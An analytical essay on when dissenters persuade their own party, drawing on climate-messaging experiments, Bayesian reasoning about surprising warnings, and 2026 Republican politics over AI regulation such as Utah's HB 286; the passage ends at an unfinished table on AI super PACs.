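Dissenters might still help by making an issue look less like a fight between the parties. In an experiment with almost 3,000 respondents, Merkley and Stecula (2021, *Party Cues in the News*) found that Republicans reacted against Democratic messages about climate change, but that a sign of agreement between the parties weakened the backlash. A Republican who appears beside a Democrat may therefore reduce the backlash without persuading anybody directly, as long as the audience believes that he represents his party. Newt Gingrich was more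 likely to be seen that way when he sat next to Nancy Pelosi in 2008 than an unknown congressman would have been.

In one experiment that Bolsen and colleagues describe, Republicans were more likely to support a climate proposal on a ballot when Republican politicians endorsed it, and much of the effect seemed to come from thinking that other Republicans supported it too. In another, Republicans became more likely to reject misinformation about climate change after reading a message from Republican senators.

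Many Republicans may also misjudge what other Republicans think. In a 2016 survey of 1,065 people by Van Boven and colleagues, Republicans rated their own belief in climate change on a scale from −3 to 3. Their average was 0.67, but they guessed that the average Republican would score 0.41. Someone who privately agrees with a dissenter may therefore think hardly anyone else in the party does. A leader or a large group can correct that mistake more convincingly than one person can.

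### Real dissenters and their stories

In the summer of 2019, a month-long advertising campaign tried some real messengers on Republicans. Goldberg, Gustafson and colleagues (2021) reported the results in *Shifting Republican Views on Climate Change through Targeted Advertising*. The Journalist's Resource describes the online videos, which featured four speakers:

- Bob Inglis.
- Ron Keys, a retired Air Force general, who said that rising seas were affecting at least 19 American bases around the world.
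- Katharine Hayhoe, a climate scientist and evangelical Christian.
- Jerry Taylor, a Republican who ran a centrist think tank called the Niskanen Center.

The researchers randomly chose which zip codes in two politically competitive congressional districts would get the video advertisements. One district was near St. Louis, Missouri, and the other near Atlanta, Georgia. People in the chosen areas received about seven videos on average. The researchers then surveyed 1,600 people, half of them from areas that did not get the advertisements.

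| Belief | Republicans with advertisements | Republicans without | Democrats with advertisements | Democrats without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global warming is real | 40% | 33% | 93% | 87% |
| Humans cause it | 29% | 19% | 85% | 76% |
| It will harm future generations | 41% | 25% | Not reported | Not reported |

Thomson Reuters Foundation (2021) adds that the importance conservatives gave to the issue rose by 11 points. These are large changes for a month of online advertising. People saw the videos among everything else on their screens, which makes the experiment more realistic than paying participants to read a paragraph.

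But the survey included only 540 Republicans. If about half of them lived in the areas with advertisements, the margin of error for each difference is roughly 7 or 8 points. The 7-point gain in belief that global warming is real could therefore be chance, while the 16-point gain in concern for future generations probably isn't. The true margin is wider because the advertisements were assigned to whole zip codes and neighbours tend to think alike, although the researchers may have regained some precision by adjusting for other differences.

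The campaign also chose a favourable audience. Grist reported that an advertising company used models to find conservatives whose views on climate change were near the middle. Goldberg thinks people in politically mixed places are easier to persuade because they meet opposing views more often. Nobody knows how the videos would have done in a district like the one that rejected Inglis, or how long the effect lasted.

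The bigger problem for judging dissenters is that the experiment compared advertisements with no advertisements. It did not compare Inglis with the other three speakers, or any of them with a Democrat reading the same script. Democrats' belief in the first two statements rose by 6 and 9 points, nearly as much as Republicans' did, though Democrats had no reason to see Inglis as one of their own. The facts in the videos may therefore explain much of the increase. The results do show that a campaign including Inglis can persuade moderate Republicans, which is more than Goreham achieved with Inglis's words.

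Inglis also had a story about changing his mind. The Christian Science Monitor's *GOP group aims to educate fellow Republicans on climate change* reported that he called his younger self "ignorant" about the subject. Zhou's paragraph did not mention whether Goreham had ever thought differently.

The best test of whether such a story helps comes from another controversy, over genetically modified crops. Mark Lynas, a British environmentalist, had campaigned against the crops and helped destroy trial plantings. In January 2013 he apologised at a farming conference in Oxford and defended them. For *Conversion messages and attitude change* (2019), Lyons, Hasell and colleagues showed Americans different video clips of Lynas. In one he argued for the crops, and in others he also described how he had changed his mind.

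The clips that described Lynas's conversion improved opinions of the crops more than the simple argument did. Costly credibility would predict this, but the researchers found little sign that viewers' trust in Lynas explained the difference. Viewers seemed to find the argument stronger when he told them how it had overcome his own objections.

This conclusion is less certain than the effect itself. Lyons and colleagues randomly assigned the clips but could not assign how strong each viewer found the argument, so they had to infer its role from the pattern of answers. Viewers who already liked Lynas's conclusion may have rated the argument highly for that reason. The viewers were also drawn from the American public, and presumably few belonged to the movement Lynas had left. His old allies might have reacted much worse to an account of how wrong they had all been.

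Even so, the result suggests that dissenters should explain what changed their minds rather than what they lost by speaking out. A listener who has already dismissed Inglis as a convert may not care that he lost his seat, but can still consider what he says the Antarctic ice cores showed.

### Are leaders and groups more persuasive than lone dissenters?

These results may differ because sitting leaders and groups of members can persuade their own side, while lone or former members mostly can't. The table lists the four experiments most relevant to this idea.

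| Experiment | Speakers who might appeal to Republicans | Random comparison | Result among Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou | One unknown former congressman | The same words from a Democrat | No clear difference |
| Bolsen and colleagues | Unnamed "Republican Party leaders" | The same appeal without a source | More persuasive on some questions |
| Pink and colleagues | Trump and other prominent Republicans | A neutral message, or Democrats endorsing the vaccine | Higher intention to get vaccinated |
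| Goldberg and colleagues | Inglis, Keys, Hayhoe and Taylor | No advertisements | More belief in climate change |

Each of the four experiments supports a conclusion about the comparison it made. The idea that leaders and groups do better rests on comparing one row with another, and nobody randomly assigned people to rows. None of the experiments compared a sitting politician with a former one, or one Republican with many.

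The studies in the table also differ in other ways that could explain the results. Zhou asked mainly about taxes and regulation, while Bolsen and colleagues and Goldberg and colleagues found their clearest changes in beliefs about climate change. Those beliefs may be easier to shift because accepting a fact doesn't commit anyone to paying for a policy. Getting vaccinated is a personal decision that Republicans could make without supporting a Democratic policy. Zhou's experiment was also the earliest and had about 53 people in each group.

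Two of the speakers fit the explanation badly. Trump had left office by the time Pink and colleagues tested his endorsement, and Inglis had lost his seat nine years before the advertising campaign. Trump's case suggests that being able to speak for the party, as he still could, matters more than holding office. Inglis could not speak for the party, but he appeared alongside a general and an evangelical scientist, so the campaign's success shows little about what he would have achieved alone.

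A narrower version of the explanation therefore seems more plausible. Republicans may be more willing to follow a Republican when they think many others in the party already agree or soon will. A message from "Republican Party leaders" or Trump immediately gives that impression. A message from an unknown former congressman does not, and he has no seat to lose by dissenting. Readers who dislike his message can also easily stop counting him as a Republican.

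A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could show everyone Goreham's paragraph but randomly describe him as a former congressman, a sitting one, the Republican leader in the House, or one of fifty House Republicans who had signed the same statement. If answers varied as widely as they did in Zhou's experiment, the researchers would need about 400 people per group for a good chance of detecting a one-point difference on the same scale.

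The evidence that a lone dissenter can persuade their own side is weak. In Baum and Groeling's study, Republican students responded to Republican critics of Bush, but the result was weak, and the students saw several sitting members of Congress rather than one outcast. Zhou found no advantage for a Republican messenger over a Democratic one. The successes of Republican leaders are better evidence of what happens when a party changes direction than of whether a dissenter can persuade it.

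A dissenter who wants to change their own party probably has to win over some of its leaders, or enough ordinary members to look like a faction. Most of this persuasion happens in private, where surveys and advertisements don't reach. Each recruit may reassure Republicans, even as the dissent becomes less surprising to everyone else.

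## How surprise fades as a position spreads

A dissenter who recruits allies loses surprise value. How much he loses depends on why the others are speaking, as the examples below show with simple arithmetic. Their probabilities are invented, since nobody knows the true ones for any real warning.

### How far one warning should move a listener

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20 percent chance that some danger is real, and then hears a warning about it from someone whose own side denies it. Bayes' rule, the standard rule in probability for changing a belief in response to evidence, gives the listener's new odds:

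posterior odds = prior odds × P(warns | danger real) / P(warns | danger not real)

Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a 20 percent chance means odds of 0.20 to 0.80, or 0.25. The prior odds are the listener's odds before the warning, and the posterior odds are those after it. P(warns | danger real) is the probability that this speaker would warn if the danger were real, and P(warns | danger not real) is the probability that he would warn if it were not. The first probability divided by the second is the *likelihood ratio*, which measures how much the warning should change the listener's odds.

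A listener might start out believing there is a 20 percent chance that a danger is real, which is odds of 0.25. If speakers of this kind hardly ever warn, so that 10 percent would do so if the danger were real and 1 percent if it were not, a warning is 10 times as likely when the danger is real. Hearing one raises the listener's odds to 2.5, a probability of 71 percent. If warnings have become common on the speaker's side, so that 60 percent would warn if the danger were real and 40 percent if it were not, the ratio is only 1.5, and a warning raises the listener's probability from 20 to 27 percent.

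A warning doesn't lose its value simply because more people give it. Suppose 60 percent would warn if the danger were real and 6 percent if it were not. Warnings are six times as common as in the first case, but the ratio is still 10, so the listener still ends up 71 percent confident that the danger is real.

| Situation | Would warn if danger is real | Would warn if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Belief after a warning | Belief after silence |
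|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare warning | 10% | 1% | 10 | 71% | 18.5% |
| Common warning, often given without good reason | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 27% | 14% |
| Common warning, seldom given without good reason | 60% | 6% | 10 | 71% | 10% |

A warning loses value when the chance of a false alarm rises by a larger factor than the chance of a justified warning. This can happen when warning does less harm to the messenger, for example because a party stops punishing it or television programmes start inviting the people who do it. It can also happen when warning becomes fashionable, because some people will dissent if it makes them look independent. Chen and Ishida (2015), in *Careerist experts and political incorrectness*, show that even unbiased experts may sometimes take an unpopular position to protect their reputations.

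Surprise is useful to a listener when it comes from knowing that the speaker would normally need a strong reason to say such a thing. A politician who makes wild statements at random also surprises people, but he is as likely to warn of an imaginary danger as a real one, so his ratio is 1 and his warnings are not evidence of danger.

Later warnings also change opinion less because listeners are already closer to certainty, whatever the speakers' motives. A listener whose confidence rose from 20 to 71 percent after the first warning goes to 96 percent after a second, independent warning with a likelihood ratio of 10, and above 99 percent after a third. All three warnings are equally good evidence, but they move him by 51, 25 and less than 4 points. A campaigner who measured only the change in opinion might wrongly conclude that the later speakers were less credible.

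### What silence tells a listener

The last column of the table follows from the same rule. When warnings are rare, 90 percent of speakers would stay silent if the danger were real and 99 percent if it were not, so silence is weak evidence against the danger and lowers the listener's estimate only from 20 to 18.5 percent. When warnings are common, silence is stronger evidence, and the estimate falls to 14 percent.

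The two possible changes must balance, weighted by how likely each is. In the common case, the listener would hear a warning 44 percent of the time and move to 27 percent, and would hear silence 56 percent of the time and move to 14 percent. The weighted average is the original 20 percent. *Calibrate Your Ad Response*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, applies this to car advertisements. Someone who expects to like a car more after watching its advertisement should like it less when the company chooses not to show one.

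People often forget to account for those who stay silent. A listener who hears warnings from three people in a group of five and ignores the two who kept quiet will raise his estimate of the danger too much. With the figures for the common case, three warnings multiply his odds by about 3.4, but the two silences cut this to 1.5, the same as one warning. Silence counts only if the two could have spoken and he would have heard about it. A company employee bound by a confidentiality agreement may be silent for reasons unrelated to the danger.

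### Repetition, copying and reclassification

Suppose the speaker repeats the speech a month later. Having warned once, he would almost certainly warn again whether or not the danger was real, so the repetition has a likelihood ratio of about 1. A listener who heard the first speech should therefore still put the probability that the danger is real at 71 percent.

Colin Powell, who had been President George W. Bush's secretary of state, made news in 2008 by endorsing Barack Obama. He supported the Democratic candidate again in 2012, 2016 and 2020. Each endorsement was a new choice between candidates, but by 2020 probably few people expected him to choose differently.

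Repeating a warning can still be useful. It reaches people who missed the first speech, and it is new evidence if something has happened since that might have changed the speaker's mind. For example, the speaker might be 90 percent likely to repeat the warning if the danger were real but only 60 percent likely if it were not, because the new facts might have reassured him. Repeating it would then have a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and should raise a listener's confidence in the danger from 71 to 79 percent. Withdrawing it should lower that confidence to 38 percent. The same reasoning applies to AI staff who repeat a warning with each new model.

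When several people take the same position, the listener needs to know whether they reached it independently. Five independent speakers, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, have a combined ratio of 32, which should raise the listener's confidence in the position from 20 to 89 percent. If one of them studied the question and the other four copied that person without checking, the combined ratio is only 2, and the listener's confidence should rise only to 33 percent.

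Speakers are independent here if, once we know whether the danger is real, one person's warning does not help predict another's. People who have met can still be independent, but five senators who read the same briefing are not, even if they dislike each other. The hundreds of former Republican staffers who endorsed Kamala Harris in 2024 presumably shared many experiences and news sources, so a voter should not count them as hundreds of separate pieces of evidence.

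A group of independent dissenters can be more informative than its first member was, even after each new speech has become unremarkable. Six speakers with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 each are together slightly better evidence than one with a ratio of 10, provided the listener has not ignored others who stayed silent.

A speaker's warning persuades listeners much less once they believe he has joined the other side. They expect him to warn whether or not the danger is real, perhaps 95 percent of the time if it is and 90 percent if it is not. The ratio of these rates is barely above 1, so his warning raises a listener's estimate of the probability that the danger is real only from 20 to 21 percent. He could still surprise listeners by saying that the danger had passed, but he would not want to say that if he believes it is real.

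Even slight suspicion that a speaker is a convert makes his warning much less persuasive. Suppose a listener is 90 percent sure that the speaker is a real member of his own side, who would give the warning 10 percent of the time if it were true and 1 percent if it were false. The listener thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the speaker is a convert, who would give it 95 percent of the time if it were true and 90 percent if it were false. Averaged over both possibilities, the warning is only 1.9 times as likely if it is true as if it is false. Hearing it therefore raises the listener's confidence in the claim to only 32 percent, compared with 71 percent if he had no suspicion. Because converts warn so much more often than real members, it also raises his suspicion that the speaker is a convert from 10 to 78 percent.

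This may help explain why the accusers in Robison's experiments only had to make another motive seem possible, without proving it. It also shows how a long record of loyalty can help. If the listener starts with a suspicion of 1 percent, the warning takes him to 59 percent.

The ratio can fall below 1 if listeners think a speaker is more likely to say something when it is false. *The Effect of Biased Communications On Both Trusting and Suspicious Voters* (Cohen, Redlawsk and Pierce, 2013) models rational voters and describes situations in which negative information about a candidate strengthens a voter's good opinion of that candidate. A reaction that looks stubborn may therefore come from distrust of the source.

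People do not always weigh evidence as Bayes' rule prescribes. In a 1979 experiment by Charles Lord and colleagues, people were more critical of research on whether the death penalty deters crime when its findings went against their view of the penalty. A listener who dislikes a warning's conclusion may likewise find reasons to give the warning less weight than it deserves as evidence.

### Why a biased adviser can be useful

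Political scientists and economists have made similar arguments about decision-makers who rely on advisers. In 1985 Randall Calvert showed that a rational decision-maker should sometimes seek advice from a biased source, even if it is no easier to get than neutral advice. Such an adviser seldom contradicts what the decision-maker already believes, but when that happens, the advice is very informative.

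Advice is useful only if it could change a decision. Suppose a conservative legislator will vote for a safety law if he thinks the danger is more likely than not. If he starts out thinking the chance is 20 percent, he needs a warning that is more than four times as likely to be given when the danger is real as when it isn't. A fellow conservative who almost never warns might provide one, but an environmentalist who warns about everything never will. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applies Calvert's argument to foreign policy, where an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can alert a leader to the harm a plan would do.

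*Learning and signalling by advisor selection* (Letterie and Swank, 1997) adds an audience that the decision-maker has to convince. A policy-maker favours a project but needs a sceptical parliament to approve it, and only the adviser knows how good the project is. Suppose the project's value is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 10, and each person adds a personal leaning to that value before deciding whether to support the project.

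An adviser with a leaning of 2 recommends the project whenever its value is above −2, so parliament can infer an average value of 4 from his approval. That is too low to persuade a member with a leaning of −7. An adviser with a leaning of −5 recommends the project only when its value is above 5, so his approval implies an average of 7.5, which is just enough to persuade that member.

But the sceptical adviser will approve the project only 25 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for the friendlier one, so a policy-maker who chooses the sceptic for his greater persuasiveness risks losing a project that she would have been right to pursue. An adviser with a leaning of −11 would object whatever the project's value, so nobody would learn anything from his objection. Much the same is true of a reclassified speaker, whose warning everybody expects.

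### Why it took Nixon to go to China

President Richard Nixon built his career on opposing communism, then opened relations with communist China in the early 1970s. In *When Does It Take a Nixon to Go to China?*, Cukierman and Tommasi (1998) explain why voters may accept a policy more readily from a politician who would normally oppose it. A left-wing president who proposed friendship with China might simply like the idea, but voters could assume that Nixon had a good reason.

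In Cukierman and Tommasi's 1995 draft, a left-wing leader knows whether circumstances call for a big shift to the left, a big shift to the right or neither. Voters don't know this, but his proposal needs their approval. He proposes a left-wing policy when circumstances call for it, and also when they call for neither, because he likes such policies. He proposes a right-wing policy only when the case for it is strong enough to overcome his own preferences. Voters therefore believe him completely when he proposes a right-wing policy, and approve it.

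When a left-wing leader proposes a left-wing policy, voters' belief that circumstances justify it depends on how common such circumstances are. If big shifts to the left and to the right are each necessary 10 percent of the time, voters give the proposal an 11 percent chance of being justified and reject it. If each is necessary 30 percent of the time, they give it a 43 percent chance and still reject it. Once each is necessary more than a third of the time, they think the policy is more likely than not to be justified, so they no longer need to hear it from a right-wing leader.

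An unlikely messenger can lose his advantage without becoming less credible, because people start believing the likely ones too. If a danger becomes obvious enough, a Democrat's warning about it may persuade people who once needed to hear it from a Republican.

Cukierman and Tommasi give several examples of unlikely reformers. Menachem Begin, a hawkish Israeli prime minister, returned the Sinai to Egypt in exchange for peace. Carlos Menem, who led Argentina's traditionally protectionist Peronists, privatised state companies and opened the economy. They also cite a review of 13 cases of market reform, only three of them under right-wing governments.

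This is a suggestive but weak test. Margaret Thatcher carried out market reforms that her party favoured, as Cukierman and Tommasi acknowledge, and a left-wing government may introduce such reforms because it happens to be in office when a crisis makes them unavoidable. Nixon, Begin and Menem also led their governments. They could act on what they said, and their parties could not easily expel them, so we can infer little from their success about a junior member of Congress who breaks with his leaders.

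Cowen and Sutter (1998), in *Why Only Nixon Could Go to China*, distinguish disputes about facts, on which everyone could in principle agree, from disputes about values, on which they cannot. Politicians know which kind a dispute is, but voters do not. When a right-wing president supports a left-wing policy, voters can infer that the facts favour it. A dissenter who argues only from values that his own side rejects gives voters no such reason to reconsider, and is easier to call a convert.

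### Why honest members hold back

A surprising warning can be very informative, but honest members of a group may not give one even when they have good reason. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, shows why this can happen even when they care only about good decisions.

Morris gives the example of a Cold War foreign policy analyst who favours better relations with Cuba but is not soft on communism. If she recommends better relations, officials may suspect that she is soft on communism and discount her advice on everything else. The more she hopes to influence later decisions, the stronger her reason to misreport her opinion now.

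In the model, the adviser is either honest or biased towards one recommendation. Making that recommendation always damages her reputation, even if she turns out to be right, because biased advisers make it more often. Suppose the decision-maker is 80 percent sure that she is honest, honest advisers have correct information three times in four, and biased advisers always make the recommendation they favour. If she makes that recommendation and turns out to be right, his confidence in her honesty falls to 75 percent. If she turns out to be wrong, it falls to 50 percent. If she makes the other recommendation, his confidence rises to 100 percent, whether or not she was right.

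When an adviser cares enough about later decisions, she gives the safe recommendation whatever she believes. The decision-maker knows this, so he learns nothing from her advice, and both are worse off even though they want the same thing.

Morris's adviser has to say something, so she protects herself by giving false advice. A member of Congress can usually get much the same protection by keeping quiet, which is easier on the conscience. Keeping quiet for this reason also makes silence uninformative, as in the rare case above, where most people who knew about the danger would still say nothing.

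The result depends on the adviser being unable to prove what she knows. If she could show the decision-maker her evidence, concern for her reputation could make her tell the truth. A dissenter therefore has a practical reason to produce documents instead of asking listeners to trust him. An adviser who values honesty for its own sake is also more likely to tell the truth.

Morris builds on an argument Glenn Loury made in 1994. The people most faithful to a community's values also tend to be the ones who most want its good opinion. So when somebody risks that opinion by saying something offensive, listeners infer that he probably wasn't very faithful. This is another reason reclassifying him can be reasonable.

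Loury's argument also suggests that once some undoubtedly loyal members have spoken, others might be able to follow with less damage to their reputations, because speaking is then weaker evidence of disloyalty. Newcomers who believed in the danger all along keep the likelihood ratio high, but those who have little reason to give the warning except that it is now safe lower the ratio.

### Surprising newspaper endorsements

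Newspapers provide some of the best measurements of the effect of surprise outside a laboratory. *Media Bias and Influence* (Chiang and Knight, 2011) studied whether readers moved towards the presidential candidate their newspaper endorsed, and whether they moved further when the newspaper usually favoured the other party.

The data came from daily surveys of hundreds of voters before the 2000 and 2004 elections. In their 2008 working paper, Knight and Chiang used responses from 32,014 of these voters, about 12 percent of whom answered after their newspaper had published its endorsement. They could therefore compare readers of the same newspaper who answered before and after the endorsement. Comparing readers of different newspapers would have been misleading, since people tend to choose a newspaper that suits their politics.

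To measure surprise, the researchers predicted each newspaper's endorsement from its owner and its readers' preferences. They gave The New York Times a 90 percent chance of endorsing the Democrat in 2000, The Washington Post 54 percent and The Dallas Morning News 17 percent. The New York Times's endorsement of Al Gore and The Dallas Morning News's endorsement of George W. Bush each persuaded less than 1 percent of readers to change candidates. The most surprising endorsements among the 20 largest newspapers, from the Denver Post and the Chicago Sun-Times, persuaded about 3 percent of readers. Both newspapers endorsed the other party's candidate in 2004.

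The researchers calculated each newspaper's influence from one estimate of the overall effect of credibility, so they did not observe 3 percent of Denver Post readers switching. The formula also implies that a New York Times endorsement of Bush would have moved its readers nine times as far as its endorsement of Gore did. That fits Bayes' rule, since readers learn very little from an endorsement they were already 90 percent sure of, but the researchers could not observe the larger effect because the newspaper endorsed Gore.

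Some more direct evidence comes from graphs of readers' voting intentions, which shifted immediately after surprising endorsements and hardly at all after expected ones. In a model that treated all endorsements alike, the effect was small and could have been due to chance. The effect of credibility was stronger among moderate readers, so it does not simply reflect partisan newspapers having few readers left to persuade.

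Some checks weakened the result. It was significant only at the 10 percent level when the researchers allowed each newspaper's readers to follow their own trend over time. It was not significant when they predicted endorsements from the politics of the local area instead of the newspaper's actual readers. When they separated the two elections, only the result for 2004 was significant.

There is reasonable evidence that surprising endorsements persuade more people than expected ones, but the effect is modest. Even the strongest endorsements failed to change the minds of about 97 percent of readers. Like Baum and Groeling's largest result, this one is about news organisations, not politicians, so a Republican who endorses a Democrat might persuade more or fewer people.

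### How the news makes dissent look common

People judge whether dissent is surprising from what they see, and the news does not show them a representative sample. Groeling and Baum found that the evening news over-represented criticism of a president by his own party and under-represented support for him, both in ordinary periods and after major American uses of military force.

This selection could make surprise fade faster than dissent spreads. For example, 90 members of the president's party might praise him in interviews while ten criticise him. If the evening news broadcasts half of the critical remarks and one in eighteen of the favourable ones, viewers see five critics and five supporters. A viewer who assumes these ten people are typical will think half the party has turned against the president, and will not be very surprised by the next critic.

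The same habit helps the first dissenters, who get far more attention than their numbers justify. It may also help later ones if people in their party come to think dissent is common. Groeling and Baum studied which remarks journalists chose and did not measure how common dissent seemed to viewers, so both effects are plausible but are not findings of their study.

### Republicans who endorsed Democrats

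The presidential elections from 2016 to 2024 look like a natural test of fading surprise because Donald Trump was the Republican candidate in all three and some prominent Republicans supported his opponent each time. In 2016 they included Meg Whitman, a business executive and former Republican candidate for governor of California. In 2020 John Kasich, a former Republican governor of Ohio, spoke for Joe Biden at the Democratic convention. By 2024 former Republican officials were regularly endorsing the Democratic candidate.

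Dick Cheney's endorsement of Harris that year was still startling, because he had been Bush's vice-president and liberals had despised him for decades. Voters who had come to expect such endorsements from moderate former officials had less reason to expect one from him. But his daughter Liz had already broken with Trump and lost her seat in Congress, so listeners could also attribute his decision to family loyalty. People may stop being surprised by a familiar type of dissenter but still be surprised by a different type.

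There is little sign that the endorsements won over many Republicans. In national exit polls, about 5 to 8 percent of Republicans said they voted for the Democrat in each of the three elections, and the share did not rise over time. Similarly, about 4 percent of the Republicans Loustau and Young questioned in 2024 preferred Harris.

These figures cannot show whether the endorsements had lost their effect. Republicans who disliked Trump may have stopped calling themselves Republicans and so dropped out of the polls' Republican totals. The share voting for Democrats might have been even lower without the endorsements. The elections also differed in their Democratic candidates and in what voters already knew about Trump, who was a new politician in 2016 and a former president by 2024.

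A direct test of fading would have to separate the number of earlier dissenters from everything else that changes over time. Chiang and Knight compared newspapers that differed in how surprising their endorsements were, but did not follow one position as it spread. By Groeling's account, *War Stories*, his 2009 book with Baum, examines how the public's interpretation of politicians' messages changes over the course of a conflict. But fading surprise would be hard to isolate there, because people also learn about a war from casualties and battles. An experiment could avoid this problem by showing everyone the same Republican critic but telling some people that he was the first and others that he was the fiftieth.

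Bayes' rule implies that warnings should count as weaker evidence when false alarms multiply faster than justified warnings. It is much less certain how quickly real audiences lose interest as the number of dissenters grows.

### What can grow as surprise fades

A position can also gain strength as it spreads. The economist Timur Kuran argued that many people hide their real opinions because they fear the reaction, and that each has a threshold, the number of others who must speak first. Each new speaker makes it safer for the next, so a small change can have a large effect.

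Suppose ten members of a party privately accept a warning that the party rejects. One will speak out regardless of what the others do. Two will each speak once two people have spoken, and the other seven will speak once three, four, five and so on up to nine people have, respectively. Only the first person speaks, because nobody is willing to be second. If one of the two who need two people to speak first becomes slightly braver and needs only one, she speaks second. The other then speaks, and the rest follow one at a time until all ten have spoken.

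An observer would see a nearly unanimous party change its position very quickly, although only one person had changed, and only slightly. Such shifts are also hard to predict because, before the change, the nine silent members would have looked just like people who rejected the warning.

The later speakers in this example waited for others to speak first, but they may have reached their opinions independently years earlier. If so, their warnings are still separate evidence, even if they no longer surprise anyone. Warnings from people who adopted the opinion only because others had add no evidence. To tell the two groups apart, a listener would have to ask what each person believed or wrote before it was safe to speak out.

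A visible norm can also persuade people who are not weighing evidence. Republicans in Van Boven and colleagues' survey underestimated how much other Republicans believed in climate change, and a visible norm could correct that mistake. Visible agreement may also reduce hostility between parties, as it did in Merkley and Stecula's experiment on climate messages.

The surprise of hearing a critic and the number of critics therefore probably matter to different audiences. Independent voters have no loyalty to the party and little reason to care whether its members approve, so the first few Republican critics may be the most useful to them. A Republican who privately agrees with the critics may wait until many others have spoken out before doing the same.

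## Republicans and conservatives who warn about AI

Republican primary voters ended Bob Inglis's career in Congress, but in June 2026 they backed Doug Fiefia, a member of the Utah House of Representatives who had spent months at odds with a Republican White House over AI. He beat a sitting state senator by 69.5 percent to 30.5, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

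Fiefia managed technology sales at Google and Workday before he entered the legislature in January 2025. His 2026 bill, HB 286, covered developers that train AI models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and put its heaviest duties on those earning at least $500 million a year. These companies would have had to publish a public safety plan, and a child protection plan as well if they ran a popular chatbot that minors were likely to use. They would have had 15 days to report safety incidents to a state office, and the bill would have let whistleblowers sue.

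On 12 February the White House wrote to the Utah Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to Fiefia's bill, HB 286, and considered it "an unfixable bill". The bill passed a House committee unopposed, then died in the Senate. Fiefia's dissent didn't end his career, but it may have led to his bill's defeat, which could be the worse loss for a politician who mainly wants the law to pass.

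### Whom they break with

Republicans who warn about AI mostly disagree with the president and with technology investors, and their voters seem to agree with them more than with the White House. Inglis, by contrast, disagreed with many of the voters who could vote him out.

Trump wants a single national policy on AI that overrides state laws. In December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, which directed federal lawyers to challenge those laws. In *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, Leicht traces the order to David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised Trump on AI, and describes an "accelerationist coalition" that then had to deliver on it.

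Republican lawmakers have been less united. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from Trump's main tax and spending bill, so a Republican senator who opposed the ban at that point agreed with nearly all the others. When a House draft proposed a three-year freeze in 2026, Fiefia and 202 other state lawmakers signed a letter against it.

Two analyses disagree about how unusual it is for a Republican to support AI regulation. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) used votes and public statements to rate every member of Congress from 1 (AI sceptic) to 5 (AI booster). The parties' averages were far apart only on data centres, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. They were close on safety, regulation, jobs and national security, which suggests that a Republican who wants safety rules is hardly a dissenter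 in Congress. Penta's *What June 2 Tells Us About AI in the Next Congress* shows a wide gap on regulation, which would make the same Republican a clear dissenter. On its scale from −100 for the most regulation to +100 for the least, Democrats averaged −31.1 and Republicans +34.1, with little overlap.

Polls of Republican voters in 2025 were consistent with Newsweek's scores. The Pew Research Center found that about half of both Republicans and Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. In a Gallup survey, roughly four in five Republicans wanted the government to keep safety rules for AI even if development slowed.

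The 2026 figures are mostly about data centres. In a May Gallup survey cited by Newsweek, seven in ten Americans opposed having one in their own community. That figure is not broken down by party. But *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that voters went against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states that November. The industry would probably have won more than one of them if most Republicans had been on its side.

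These results show that Republicans will vote against the AI industry, but they are weak evidence of how a Republican audience would receive a warning of catastrophe. A voter can oppose a data centre because of its water use or the electricity bill without thinking about human extinction.

The White House saw Fiefia as a dissenter on AI, but if most Republicans in his district agreed with him, his position was an ordinary one for a Republican there.

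### Greene, Hawley, Bannon and DeSantis

Several nationally known conservatives had warned about AI before Fiefia introduced his bill. The last column shows whether Republican primary voters had a chance to punish them for it in 2026.

| Speaker | Position on AI | Facing Republican primary voters in 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Marjorie Taylor Greene, congresswoman from Georgia | June 2025: came out against the ten-year ban on state AI laws | No, she resigned in January |
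| Josh Hawley, senator from Missouri | September 2025: proposed compulsory federal testing of advanced AI before release | No, his term runs until January 2031 |
| Steve Bannon, broadcaster and former Trump adviser | October 2025: signed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence for now | No, he holds no office |
| Ron DeSantis, governor of Florida | December 2025: proposed state rules on AI despite Trump's push for a national policy | No, he had reached his term limit |
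| Doug Fiefia, Utah legislator | Early 2026: sponsored HB 286 | Yes, and he won |

AI probably had little to do with Greene's loss of Trump's support or her later departure from Congress. In June 2025 she said she had voted for the tax and spending bill without knowing that it contained the ban, and would have opposed it if she had known. Trump did not withdraw his endorsement until November. By then the two had quarrelled over Gaza, health insurance subsidies and the release of the files on Jeffrey Epstein, and Greene blamed the break on the Epstein files. Almost the whole Senate had also taken her side on the ban. Claiming that she was punished for her position on AI repeats the mistake that later accounts of Inglis's defeat made about climate change, and the case for it is weaker.

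Hawley is the best example of somebody who seems not to have suffered for warning about AI. He and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal called for licensing advanced AI models in 2023, and he won re-election in 2024. He has also attacked large technology companies for most of his career, so his position on AI probably surprised few people who follow him.

DeSantis ran against Trump for the 2024 Republican nomination. A listener could attribute his resistance to Trump's AI policy to that rivalry, or to a governor's ordinary dislike of Washington overriding state law. Either motive would lead him to say much the same thing whether or not AI was dangerous.

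Bannon's position is the most extreme of the five. The statement he signed, organised by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, called for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities) until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Glenn Beck, one of the conservative movement's best-known broadcasters, signed it too. Inglis had angered conservative activists by telling them to turn Beck off, but a dissenter on AI could now have Beck on his side.

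Four of the five never faced a primary after speaking out, so their survival is almost no evidence of what Republican voters will tolerate. The remaining case is Fiefia's race, and understanding it requires some account of the money in Utah that month.

### Two networks of donors

Most of the money in AI politics has gone through two networks of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections but cannot coordinate that spending with candidates. Each network has one arm for Republicans and another for Democrats.

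| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
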